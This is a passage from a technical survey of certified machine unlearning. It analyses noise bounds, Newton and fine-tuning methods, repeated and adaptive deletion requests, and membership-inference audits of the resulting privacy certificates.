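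The stated budgets are also too optimistic, because the algorithm uses the classical noise formula. Zhang and colleagues mention that values of ε above 1 need more noise than this formula gives. For their network on MNIST, C was 10, so we can use 20 as the error bound. At ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the classical formula gives σ = 0.045, but the exact condition requires about 0.46.

The accuracy test on MNIST used σ = 0.01. With an error bound of 20, the exact condition then gives an ε of about two million. To reach ε = 1 with δ = 0.0001, each weight would need noise with a standard deviation of 64, although the norm of the entire weight vector is at most 10.

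The networks stayed accurate after Zhang and colleagues deleted 1,000 random images from each:

| Data and network | Deleted images, original | Deleted images, retrained | Deleted images, unlearned | Test images, retrained | Test images, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 88.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
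| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the unlearned network recognised the deleted images almost as well as the original and about five points better than the retrained one. This fits the measured distances, although the results varied by more than three points between runs. The update was more than ten times faster than retraining. A membership attack on CIFAR-10 was right 78.0% of the time against the unlearned network and 79.8% against the retrained one.

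### Certifying only the last layers

A company can still use the original Newton proof by applying it only to a linear layer on top of a fixed network, as Guo and colleagues did. The certificate then holds only if the fixed network was trained without the deleted data or with differential privacy. On LSUN, this approach lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

The trainable part can be nonlinear if another method provides the certificate. Koloskova and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on public photographs, replaced its last layer with a three-layer network, and unlearned only those three layers, using the noisy fine-tuning described below. With ε = 1, the model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after nine passes over the data, 10% faster than retraining the three layers. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Private training never exceeded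 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50.

The savings are small because retraining a few layers takes little computation in the first place.

### Recording each example's effect during training

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* replaces the inverse Hessian with a record of the training path. If two training runs have the same starting point and batch order but one leaves out example u, a step on a batch without u multiplies the difference between their parameters by approximately I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the batch. A step on a batch with u also adds η/b times the gradient of u, where b is the batch size.

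Propagating this gap through the remaining training steps gives a vector that predicts how the retrained model's weights will differ from the trained model's. The company computes one vector per example in advance. To delete an example later, it adds that example's vector to the weights and then adds noise. The method assumes that retraining would use the same initial weights and batch order, but it doesn't need convexity, an exact minimum or an invertible Hessian.

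The method also needs a lot of storage. The vectors for 32,000 images and a network with 11 million weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes. The vectors contain information about the people in the data, so the paper suggests that users keep their own and hand them over with a deletion request.

The error bound is proportional to ρ^T, where T is the number of training steps and ρ, which earlier denoted a failure probability, is now the largest factor by which I − ηH can lengthen a vector. Negative curvature makes ρ greater than 1. If ρ is 1.01, the bound grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

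For strongly convex losses, the paper concludes that the error shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset. That conclusion requires ρ to stay below a fixed number less than 1, but the proof also uses step sizes that shrink geometrically, which pushes ρ towards 1. If the curvature is 0.5, the first step size is 0.05 and each step is 0.5% smaller than the last, all the steps combined shrink an early error by a factor of only about 150, however much data there is. The claim of a higher deletion capacity depends on the same exponential rate.

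In the experiments, the method deleted 20% of the training examples one at a time. A logistic regression with ε = 1 ended at 87.5% accuracy, 0.25 points below retraining. A convolutional network with 21,840 parameters ended at 91.5%, 2.25 points below retraining, but with ε = 100 and δ = 0.1. The damped Newton step lost 10.25 points on that network. All the deletions took 0.03 seconds, after nine minutes of preparation. The noise formula uses the actual distance to the retrained model, which a company without a proven bound on that distance could learn only by retraining.

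### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumption about the loss, so their method covers networks with ReLU. The method first scales the original model's parameters down to norm C_0 if their norm is larger. It then takes T gradient steps on the retained data, clipping each gradient to norm C_1 and adding noise after each step.

The proof compares one run that starts from the original model with another that starts from the retrained model. After the initial shrinking, these models are at most 2C_0 apart. Each gradient step with step size γ can move them at most 2γC_1 further apart, whatever the loss looks like, and the noise in each step hides part of the distance. The certificate holds if

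σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C_0 + C_1γT)²/(ε²T).

With C_0 = 20, C_1 = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is 200 steps with σ ≈ 29. Adding all the noise in a single step would require σ ≈ 194. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, reduces the required noise further because it pulls the two runs closer together.

A second version limits the norm of the whole model to at most C_2 at every step, scaling the parameters down if necessary, before adding noise with standard deviation σ. At a fixed ε, each step multiplies δ by a constant factor. If ε = 1 and σ = 2C_2, the factor is about 0.13, so six steps bring δ below 0.00001.

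Once the certificate holds, the company can fine-tune on the retained data without adding noise, because training that never uses the deleted examples cannot weaken the guarantee. The experiments used a network with 20,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and deleted 10% of the images. The fine-tuned unlearned model reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50% took 23 and 30 passes, respectively, a smaller advantage.

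It is unclear how much of the original network survives this. In one CIFAR-10 run, weight decay halved every weight at each step. After 30 steps, less than a billionth of the original weights remained. The gradients had contributed a length of at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise had a length of about 41. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then exceeded that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information, but given these numbers, it may simply have had a better starting point.

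Dolgova and Stich derive the minimum noise this kind of proof requires. With that run's settings, including σ = 0.25, their condition implies an ε of about 6 or 7, not the stated 1.

They also found that a larger network may not recover its accuracy. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, fell from 88% to below 20% during noisy fine-tuning, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it. In a network with millions of parameters, the noise vector is much longer than the clipped gradient.

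Dolgova and Stich attribute part of the problem to the guarantee, which covers every pair of starting models in the ball, including models with random weights. A procedure that was both accurate and fast would therefore be a faster way to train from scratch, as in the earlier argument about the all-zero model.

Their remedy replaces 2C_0 with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models, and adds noise to one block of parameters at a time. They report much less damage to accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With k equal blocks, the noise vector in each step is shorter by a factor of √k if σ stays the same. But the privacy losses of the blocks add up. If the total is fixed, each block gets 1/k of it, and σ has to rise by a factor of √k unless the proof also divides the distance among the blocks.

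### Rewinding to a checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns to a checkpoint saved during the original training, repeats the remaining steps on the retained data alone, and adds noise. Training on the full data and training on the retained data start at the same point and diverge gradually, so the two runs are closer at the checkpoint than at the end.

The proof assumes a gradient bound G, a largest curvature K and gradient descent on all the data with a constant step size η. It does not need a Hessian Lipschitz constant or an exact minimum. But on a non-convex loss, each further step can multiply the gap between the runs by up to 1 + ηK, even when both use the same data. If training takes T steps and the company repeats the last R, the error bound is

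(2mG/(Kn)) · [(1 + ηKn/(n − m))^(T−R) − 1] · (1 + ηK)^R.

This bound grows exponentially, so it becomes very large after a long training run. In a test on hospital records, Mu and Klabjan trained for 78 passes of about 46 batches each, with η = 0.01, and they list an estimate of 0.21 for K. If each batch counts as a step, the part of the bound after the first factor is about 1,800 without rewinding and still about 1,460 after rewinding 74% of the way. If G is 0.59, as they estimate, and 1% of the data is deleted, achieving ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require σ ≈ 400. They estimated K from 100 randomly perturbed models, so the true value may be higher.

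For their main comparisons, they set σ to 0.01. They also replaced ReLU with SmeLU, which joins ReLU's two straight pieces with a parabola. This gives the loss a continuous slope, as their proof requires. The curvature still jumps, so a Newton update would still lack a finite M.

The larger test used a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of 100 celebrities by gender, and deleted about 2% of the data. The measure was AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Rewinding 74% of the way lowered the AUC on test images from 0.984 to 0.953, while retraining without noise kept it at 0.984.

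On the deleted images, the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.900. The retrained network scored 0.946, so part of the fall is probably damage from the noise, although Mu and Klabjan count a larger fall as better unlearning. With the same σ, Zhang and colleagues' damped Newton update lowered this AUC only from 0.9956 to 0.9949.

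## Repeated deletion requests

Deletion requests arrive one after another, but the error bounds so far cover a single update from a fully trained model. The next update starts from the model produced by the previous one, which is only near a minimum.

### Why the second request is harder

The gradient of the retained loss can be computed from the deleted examples alone only at an exact minimum such as w*, where the gradients of all examples sum to zero. After one update, the gradients of the remaining examples sum to the gradient residual instead. A second update that still uses only the deleted examples omits this residual and leaves it in the model.

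The one-dimensional loss w²/2 + w³/6 − zw shows the effect. If 98 examples have z = 0 and two have z = 5.25, w* is again 0.1. Deleting those two should move the model to 0.

| Procedure | Final distance from the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Both in one update | 0.00455 |
| One at a time, with the shortcut | 0.00239 |
| One at a time, with the gradient of all retained data | 0.00132 |

The first deletion leaves an error of 0.00106. With the shortcut, this error stays in the model and the second deletion adds its own. If the second Newton step uses the full gradient instead, it also corrects the error from the first deletion.

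Let e be the distance left by the previous update and D the distance between two successive retrained models. A full-gradient step then leaves a distance of at most

(M/2) · ‖H⁻¹‖ · (e + D)².

If D is always 0.05 and (M/2)‖H⁻¹‖ is 0.5, this bound settles at about 0.0013, no matter how many requests arrive. With the shortcut, the errors could add up to about 0.125 after 100 requests.

### One at a time or in a batch

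Guo and colleagues use the shortcut and prove by induction that the residual grows at most linearly with the number of removals. Let β be the bound on the residual's norm after one removal, and suppose that the residual u after T removals has norm at most Tβ. Subtracting the linear term u·w from the loss gives an altered loss that the current model minimizes exactly. A linear term has no curvature, so the single-removal theorem still applies, and the next update leaves a residual of norm at most β in the altered loss. Adding u back gives a total residual of norm at most (T + 1)β.

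The induction treats β as fixed, but β is inversely proportional to the number of retained examples. Once half the data has been deleted, each removal therefore uses twice as much of the budget as at the start.

Removing m examples in one batch has a worst-case bound of about m²β. The m gradients can all point the same way, which makes the Newton step m times as long. The Hessian can then change m times as much along the step, and the residual is the product of the step length and this change. When the examples are removed one at a time, each step is short and starts from a freshly computed Hessian.

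In the earlier example with a budget of 2.28 and β = 1, two single removals use 2 and stay within the budget, while a batch of two uses 4 and exceeds it. But with a batch, the company inverts the Hessian only once. Chourasia and Shah put the usual legal deadline for erasure at about a month, so a company could collect several weeks of requests.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. In a random batch the gradients mostly cancel, so the residual may be no larger than the total bound for separate removals.

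### The running total

Guo and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running total of residual bounds and compares it with the removal budget σε/c. For each request, it recomputes the Hessian on the retained data, finds the Newton step from the current model, and adds that step's data-based bound to the total. If the total is still within the budget, it takes the step. Otherwise, it retrains with a new random term b and resets the total to zero.

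On MNIST, the total grew almost linearly for both single removals and batches of ten. Deliberately atypical training data can exhaust the budget and force retraining, because removing unusual examples tends to cause long Newton steps.

The running total assumes all the residuals point the same way, so it can greatly overstate their sum. A company that stored b could instead measure the actual residual and include it in the next Newton step. This would take little extra computation, since the algorithm already goes through the retained data to compute the Hessian. Storing b would not preserve any information about the deleted examples, because b was drawn independently of the data.

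### Hidden and published models

When the company adds noise to the released parameters, it must decide whether to keep a hidden copy of the model without noise as the starting point for the next update, or keep only the noisy published model. The published model is a worse starting point, but a hidden copy may retain traces of deleted data that no noise has masked.

Chourasia and Shah prove that such traces can leak completely even if every release has a valid certificate. Suppose a company secretly stores one bit about a deleted person and publishes an extra bit with each release that matches the secret 54.7% of the time. If the company had retrained instead, the extra bit would be a fair coin flip. Each release satisfies the certificate with ε = 0.1, but a majority vote over 1,000 releases recovers the secret more than 99% of the time.

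A certificate for the whole sequence of releases rules this out. It compares all the releases, taken together, with a sequence of noisy retrained models. An observer can still compare the models before and after a deletion, because the retrained models would also differ. Zhang and colleagues' version for successive requests guarantees less than either kind of certificate, since it adds noise only to the final model.

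In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse both choices of starting point and both kinds of certificate. They study generalised linear models with Gaussian inputs and a strongly convex penalty, where the number of parameters d grows in proportion to n. They delete up to T examples one at a time, and T can be a fixed fraction of n.

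Each update follows the stopping rule described earlier, taking full-gradient Newton steps until the gradient norm is at most μτ, where μ is the curvature of the summed loss and τ is the permitted distance from the retrained model. If the planned number of Newton steps is not enough, the procedure continues with gradient descent until the check passes. It then adds fresh Gaussian noise. Because the procedure checks the gradient norm directly, the certificate does not depend on Gaussian inputs, although the step counts do.

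The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the largest increase in expected loss on new data, relative to the retrained model, at any point in the sequence.

| Next update starts from | Certificate covers | Newton steps | τ | Noise σ | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden model | Each release | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Hidden model | Whole sequence | 2 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^1.5 |
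| Published model | Each release | 2 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |
| Published model | Whole sequence | 3 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^1.5 |

The factor √T comes from combining the T releases into one long vector. If each release is within τ of its retrained counterpart, the two combined vectors are within τ√T of each other. After a single Newton step, τ is about 1/√n, so with T close to n the noise on each weight would be about as large as the weight itself. The second step makes τ small enough to avoid this.

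Starting from the published model also means that each new update starts with the old noise. If the certificate covers the whole sequence of deletions, that noise vector has a length of order 1, which is about as far as one deletion moves the retrained model. Two Newton steps then leave an error of order 1/n, but a constant factor can still put it above the tolerance. A looser tolerance would require more noise and so give the next update a worse starting point, so the method takes a third step instead. Shang and colleagues construct models for which taking fewer steps than the table lists leaves the error above the prescribed tolerance at some point in the sequence.

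### The cost of each Newton step

To avoid inverting the Hessian, Shang and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method. It solves Hs = g for the step s by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and it stops once the remaining error ‖g − Hs‖ is at most μτ/8. Let κ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The number of iterations is then at most

(√κ/2) · ln(2√κ · 8‖g‖/(μτ)),

rounded up, and never more than d. If κ is 100 and the starting gradient is 1,000 times μτ, 60 iterations are enough. In all four settings, the number of iterations per Newton step grows only as a power of log n.

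The experiments used penalised logistic regression and covered only updates from the published model, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. In the test of computation, 300 of 1,200 examples were deleted one at a time from a model with 300 parameters, on data that varied much more in one direction than in the others. With certificates that covered the whole sequence of deletions, gradient descent needed 125 to 132 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton method. Over ten runs, 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed more work than three Newton steps, and the method switched to gradient descent for them.

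A second test used inputs that varied equally in every direction. By the 300th deletion under a whole-sequence certificate, the published model was on average 2.8 away from the next retrained model. The noise formula gives a noise vector of length about 2.6, so most of this distance came from noise already in the published model. The first Newton step cut the distance to 0.12, and the final distance was about 0.00002, well below the tolerance of 0.0008.

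The largest extra loss in a sequence fell roughly as n^−1.44 for single-release certificates and n^−0.93 for whole-sequence ones, close to the predicted powers of −1.5 and −1. Fully retrained models with the same noise had almost the same extra loss, which suggests that the noise caused most of it. At these settings, the exact condition for Gaussian noise would require only about 40% as much noise as the formula gives.

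### A separate certificate for each deletion

All these guarantees compare the latest model with one retrained without any of the deleted examples. For methods that take gradient steps, such a guarantee becomes harder to meet as deletions accumulate. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) proposes comparing the latest model instead with the one that would exist if the latest deleted group had never been in the data and all earlier deletions had happened as they did.

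Each deleted group, such as all of one person's records, gets its own certificate, which remains valid after later requests. Together, the certificates do not guarantee that the model is approximately indistinguishable from one fully retrained on only the remaining data.

After each request, the method takes K noisy gradient steps on the retained data. With a smooth, strongly convex loss, every step shrinks the distance between the actual and reference runs by a factor c below 1. For a group of g examples, the runs end at most

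c^K · gL/μ

apart before counting the new noise, where μ is again the curvature of the summed loss. This limit does not depend on how many requests came before. Old noise shrinks at each step as well, so the noise and the loss of accuracy both level off. The old noise that remains also hides part of the distance, which reduces the amount of new noise needed.

In the main experiment, a model classified handwritten digits from the FEMNIST dataset, using features from a fixed image network. The training set had 279,306 images by 2,480 writers, and the data of 100 writers was deleted one writer at a time. The certificate had ε = 0.5, and the original model's accuracy was 88.4%.

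| Method | Gradient steps per request | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy steps after each request | 5 | 81.0% |
| Noisy steps after each request | 15 | 83.6% |
| Noisy steps after each request | 51 | 87.4% |
| Private training, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% |
| Full retraining | 200 | 88.3% (after the last request) |

In another test with single-image requests, an earlier gradient method needed about 340 steps per request to match the accuracy this method reached in five. However, the earlier method certified the removal of all the deleted images together.

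Separate certificates are valid only if the requests are independent. If one person's deletion request leads a colleague to make one too, the colleague's data might have stayed in the training set if the first person's had never been there. Benarroch and colleagues tested this by splitting one user's 16 identical, wrongly labelled images across several requests. The certificate allowed a Gaussian ε of 0.30. Using an attack on the final model, they measured 0.15 when all 16 images were deleted together, but 0.91 when they were deleted over eight requests. A company therefore has to certify related requests jointly. The method also assumes that each release replaces the previous one and that nobody kept a copy, which rules out models with public weights.

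### Requests that depend on the published model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows how such requests break SISA, a method that splits the data at random into shards, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. To delete an example, SISA retrains only the models whose shards contained it. If people choose their requests without seeing the model, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as under full retraining.

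Suppose every example appears twice in the data, there are three shards, and each model recognises only the examples in its own shard. The vote is correct when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If people then delete exactly the examples the vote gets right, both copies of every remaining example are in the same shard, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would reshuffle the remaining data and get about two thirds right.

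The proof fails because the requests depend on random choices made during training. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, methods are safe if training is deterministic and any noise comes after the request. Sekhari and colleagues' Newton method meets this condition. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* also lists Guo and colleagues' method as safe, but they draw b before training, and an observer who knows the data can compute b from the published model.

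For example, someone might request deletion only if the first entry of b exceeds 2σ, which happens in 2.3% of training runs. After such a request, almost every unlearned model shows a value near or above 2σ, but retraining with a new b would give a value above 2σ only 2.3% of the time. A certificate with ε = 1 allows unlearned models to exceed 2σ at most about 6.2% of the time.

Shang and colleagues leave adaptive requests to future work. Their certificate should still hold, because the gradient check applies to whichever example is deleted and each deletion uses fresh noise. The numbers of Newton steps are less certain, because the proof assumes the order of deletions is fixed in advance.

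For methods such as SISA, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* proposes hiding the random choices. The company publishes only noisy votes, which are differentially private with respect to the random split rather than the training data. Each answer uses up some of a privacy budget, and the company retrains when the budget runs out. By the paper's own account, the proven guarantees are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In experiments on three image datasets, modest noise during training stopped the paper's own attack.

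Chourasia and Shah point out that other people's requests can encode a deleted record in the retained data, a problem that hiding the random choices does not solve. They construct an algorithm that matches retraining exactly, even for adaptive requests, but still lets an attacker identify a deleted record from one later model. If the tenth request deletes the record, the attack succeeds at least 99% of the time.

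Their remedy is to keep no hidden state and to make every model differentially private for the people who remain. If a deletion guarantee has level ε_del for requests fixed in advance, and each model has privacy level ε_priv for the remaining records, then the guarantee for adaptive requests is

ε_del + p · ε_priv,

where p is the number of published models that influenced the requests. (Both levels use Rényi divergence, a different measure of privacy loss from the one in the ordinary certificate.) With both levels at 0.1 and ten such models, the total is 1.1.

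Chourasia and Shah also prove that the remaining records need some privacy, because no strong guarantee for adaptive deletion is possible if an attacker can reliably detect them. This removes much of unlearning's advantage in accuracy over private training, but unlearning still saves computation. Their method trains with noisy gradient descent and runs a few more noisy steps after each request, so the same noise protects the remaining records and erases the deleted ones. For a convex loss with a penalty, 4κ · ln(ε_priv/ε_del) steps are enough to guarantee deletion. With κ = 10 and ε_del a tenth of ε_priv, that is about 92 steps, regardless of how many examples the request covers.

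## Testing the certificate by membership-inference audits

A certificate limits how often any test can recognise deleted data, and an audit checks that limit with an actual attack. An attack that succeeds more often than the claimed ε permits refutes the certificate, but a failed attack does not prove it, because a better attack may still exceed the limit.

### From correct guesses to a lower bound

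Suppose an auditor has a retained set and six further batches of data. The auditor picks three of the six at random, trains a model on them and the retained set, and then unlearns the three batches. A guesser who sees only the unlearned model has to name the three. There are 20 possible choices. The reference model depends only on the retained set, so a guesser who saw that model instead would be right 5% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the certificate allows a success rate of at most

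e · 0.05 + 0.0001 ≈ 13.6%.

If the guesser is right in 30 of 100 repetitions, the claim is almost certainly false, because a success rate of 13.6% would produce 30 or more correct guesses in fewer than one in 10,000 such audits. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is above 22%, so ε is at least ln(0.22/0.05) ≈ 1.5. This is the audit lower bound, ε_LB.

The number of possible choices limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. With 20 choices, even a guesser who is always right shows only that ε is at least ln 20 ≈ 3, so this audit cannot refute a claim of ε = 5.

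Attacks of this kind are called membership inference. *SMI* (2026) gives the usual reason for auditing with them, which is that after effective removal, an attacker should find no traces that distinguish deleted examples from examples the model never saw. But an attack's success rate means little without a baseline. The membership attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 did slightly better against a fully retrained network than against the unlearned one, which they attribute to having used retrained networks to train the attack. A hidden random choice provides a baseline, because a guesser without information about the deleted data can only match chance.

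### Thousands of guesses in each run

Training a network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues get many guesses from each run. Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 40,500 images in the retained set and another 4,500 as candidates for deletion. Each run trains a network on the retained set and a random half of the candidates, then unlearns that half.

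The auditors score each candidate image by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the unlearned network gives to the image's correct label. They first do 50 calibration runs in which they know which candidates were included. For each image, they fit one bell curve to its scores from the runs that trained on it and then deleted it, and another to its scores from the runs that left it out. In ten fresh runs, they divide the likelihood of the image's new score under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. They guess "deleted" for the 1,500 images with the highest ratios and "never included" for the 1,500 with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.

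To convert correct guesses into ε_LB, let V be the number of correct guesses in a run and N the number of possible choices. Let N_u be the number of choices for which a given set of guesses would be right in exactly u places. If the certificate holds with δ = 0, then

Pr[V = u] ≤ N_u · e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1).

The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares unlearned models with one another, not with the reference. A standard tail bound extends this limit to the average over ten runs. The lower bound ε_LB is the largest ε at which the observed average has a probability below 5%. For example, an average above about 1,560 correct guesses out of 3,000 would rule out ε = 1.

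The restriction to δ = 0 matters because Gaussian noise does not satisfy δ = 0 for any finite ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove a version for positive δ, but its limit adds δ once for every possible set of guesses. With 4,500 candidates there are about e^4475 such sets, so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the limit useless.

A shorter argument, which their paper does not use, avoids this problem. Apply the definition of the certificate once, to the event that at least v guesses are right:

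Pr[V ≥ v] ≤ e^ε · (probability that random guessing gets at least v right) + δ.

Here δ appears only once. The reference model is the same for every hidden choice, so comparing with it directly also removes the factor of 2.

### Convex losses, where the proof applies

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited the Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues on a loss that satisfies its assumptions. The model has one parameter, and the loss has the same cubic form as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The retained examples are at z = 0 and the deleted ones at z = −10. They fitted one bell curve to 50 unlearned models and another to 50 reference models, then drew 200,000 values from the two curves and guessed which curve each value came from. The confidence level therefore accounts for sampling error in the guesses but not for errors in fitting the curves.

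The second and fourth columns below are their figures. Their noise levels match the exact Gaussian condition with δ = 0.01 and an error bound of 0.065. The third column applies the same condition to the actual distance between the two models, which was 0.22 times the bound.

| Claimed ε | Noise σ | ε at the actual distance | Audit lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.0081 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
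| 100 | 0.0054 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 29 | 6.2 |

Most of the gap between the claimed ε and the audit's result comes from the error bound. The auditors searched many settings, and the highest ratio of actual distance to bound they found was 0.22. The ratio can never exceed 0.25, because the constant in the lemma of Sekhari and colleagues is four times as large as necessary. In this example, a company could remove nearly all the slack by using the sharper constant derived earlier.

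The rest of the gap comes from how the audit measures success. At a claimed ε of 100, the guesser was wrong about 9% of the time in each direction, which gives a lower bound of 2.3 on ε. A guesser who named the unlearned model only when almost certain would make far fewer false alarms, and the same number of trials could show an ε of about 6.5. The audit could also use the Gaussian certifiability of Pandey and colleagues, which describes the whole trade-off between false alarms and detections with one number. On that scale, the same error rates give a lower bound of 2.7, about the true value.

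Output perturbation, a simpler method, shows how far the audit underestimates ε even when the error bound is tight. The method shrinks the trained model to a fixed maximum norm and adds noise. In the auditors' test on linear regression, the actual distance was almost equal to the error bound, so the claimed ε was close to the true one. Yet for a claimed ε of 10, the audit's lower bound on ε was only 2.5.

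Such an audit can miss a serious error in the Hessian Lipschitz constant M. Suppose a company claims ε = 5 on the cubic loss but uses an M ten times too low, so that σ is about 0.0037 and the actual ε is about 16. At almost the same noise level, the auditors' test gave a lower bound of 3.7, which is below 5 and so would not refute the claim. If M were twenty times too low, the lower bound would be above 8.5 and the audit would refute the claim.

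For logistic loss, the highest ratio the auditors found was 0.00003, so the distance bound was about 33,000 times the actual distance. The audit lower bound was zero. Much of the excess in the distance bound probably comes from its factor of 1/μ³, which is based on the smallest possible curvature everywhere. If a company set M a thousand times too low in this example, the noise would still be ample and no audit could detect the mistake. The result is weak evidence about other datasets, where the same mistake might leave the noise too small.

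### Deep networks

For neural networks, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the Hessian-based update of Zhang and colleagues and several uncertified methods. One of these, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the deleted data and then trains on the retained data. Another, fine-tuning, only trains further on the retained data.

The CIFAR-100 model was a small convolutional network with about 55% test accuracy. The auditors chose the candidates at random in one version of the experiment and from classes that hardly appear in the retained set in the other. They also trained a network with 825,220 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For this network, the candidates were 400 pieces of dialogue from 33 roles, and the guesser made 100 guesses per run.

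| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

When the deleted images were chosen at random, the Hessian-based update had a higher ε_LB than any other method in the study. The auditors suggest that random deletion is easier to detect because the deleted and retained images share features, which leaves traces of memorised images in the network. But gradient ascent and fine-tuning did slightly worse on deletions by class than on random ones, so this explanation does not cover every method.

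These values describe the deleted set as a whole. By the conversion formula, an ε_LB of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses, and 4.18 on Shakespeare to about 70%. The leak per guess was therefore almost the same in both experiments, and the difference in ε_LB comes mainly from making 3,000 guesses instead of 100. The method should leave the guesser at 50%, so a 71% success rate is a clear failure, although it would not prove that any particular image had been in the data.

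More noise reduced the leak but damaged the network:

| Noise σ | ε_LB | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 67% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 51% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 21% | 19% |

With the least noise, the network classified deleted images correctly far more often than test images. This gap suggests that the network retained information about the deleted images, and detecting it takes no elaborate attack. With the most noise, the audit found almost no sign of retained information, but the network had lost more than half its accuracy. None of the three noise settings gave both a low ε_LB and a useful network.

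### The methods that passed

The auditors contrast these results with those for two certified methods whose conditions held in the experiment. For the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, in the version that limits the norm of the whole model, ε_LB was about zero at every setting, even for a claimed ε of 100,000. For the rewinding method of Mu and Klabjan, all the lower bounds were small.

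The contrast is weaker than it looks because the auditors used a less sensitive test for these methods. Noise makes single images hard to guess, so they grouped the 4,500 candidates into six batches of 750. With 20 possible choices and 100 runs, even perfect guessing could have given an ε_LB of only about 3.2, so no result could have refuted a claimed ε of 100,000.

In the auditors' own tests of gradient ascent, ε_LB fell sharply as batch size grew, even though the unlearning method stayed the same. The single-image test, with guesses about 3,000 images in total, gave an ε_LB of 79.8. It was 64.1 with batches of 10 images, 10.0 with batches of 100, and 0.76 with batches of 500.

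The network in the rewinding test had also learned little that unlearning could remove. The method's proof requires gradient descent on all the data at once, and 40 such steps produced a network with about 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes. Both methods passed the audit, but these tests would probably have missed a moderate leak.

### Which claim the audit refutes

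Zhang and colleagues' error bound for the damped Hessian-based update does not assume a convex loss, but it has other conditions that the audited version did not meet. Sarmasarkar and colleagues, however, conclude that the method fails because its certificate requires convexity.

The bound requires damping larger than the norm of the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues used a damping of 200 for their CIFAR-10 network, while the auditors used 0.0005. The bound also requires a limit on the norm of the weights during training, and the auditors describe none. Their network uses ReLU, so it has no finite M.

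Most importantly, the auditors fixed the noise σ at 0.001 instead of calculating it from an error bound. They followed Zhang and colleagues, who used the same σ for their two larger networks and calculated ε with both M and the largest curvature set to 1. A lower bound of 142.5 is compatible with most of the stated range of 100 to 5,000. However, if the error bound were 47, one of the lower values that Zhang and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10, the smallest ε that noise of 0.001 could certify would be about a billion.

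The sign of the update is also uncertain. The auditors' formula subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the deleted data. This term should be added, because subtracting it would fit the network more closely to the deleted images. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they describe the gradient as that of the retained data, in which case subtracting is correct. If the code followed the formula as printed, part of the 142.5 would come from a programming error.

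The audit therefore shows that the method, as the auditors ran it, does not achieve a small ε, but it does not test the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. To test the theorem, an auditor would have to set the noise using the proved bound. With a bound of about 44, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 require a σ of about 140 on every weight, 14,000 times the noise that had already reduced test accuracy to 19%. The audit would then almost certainly find no trace of the deleted images, because the noise would have erased everything the network had learned.
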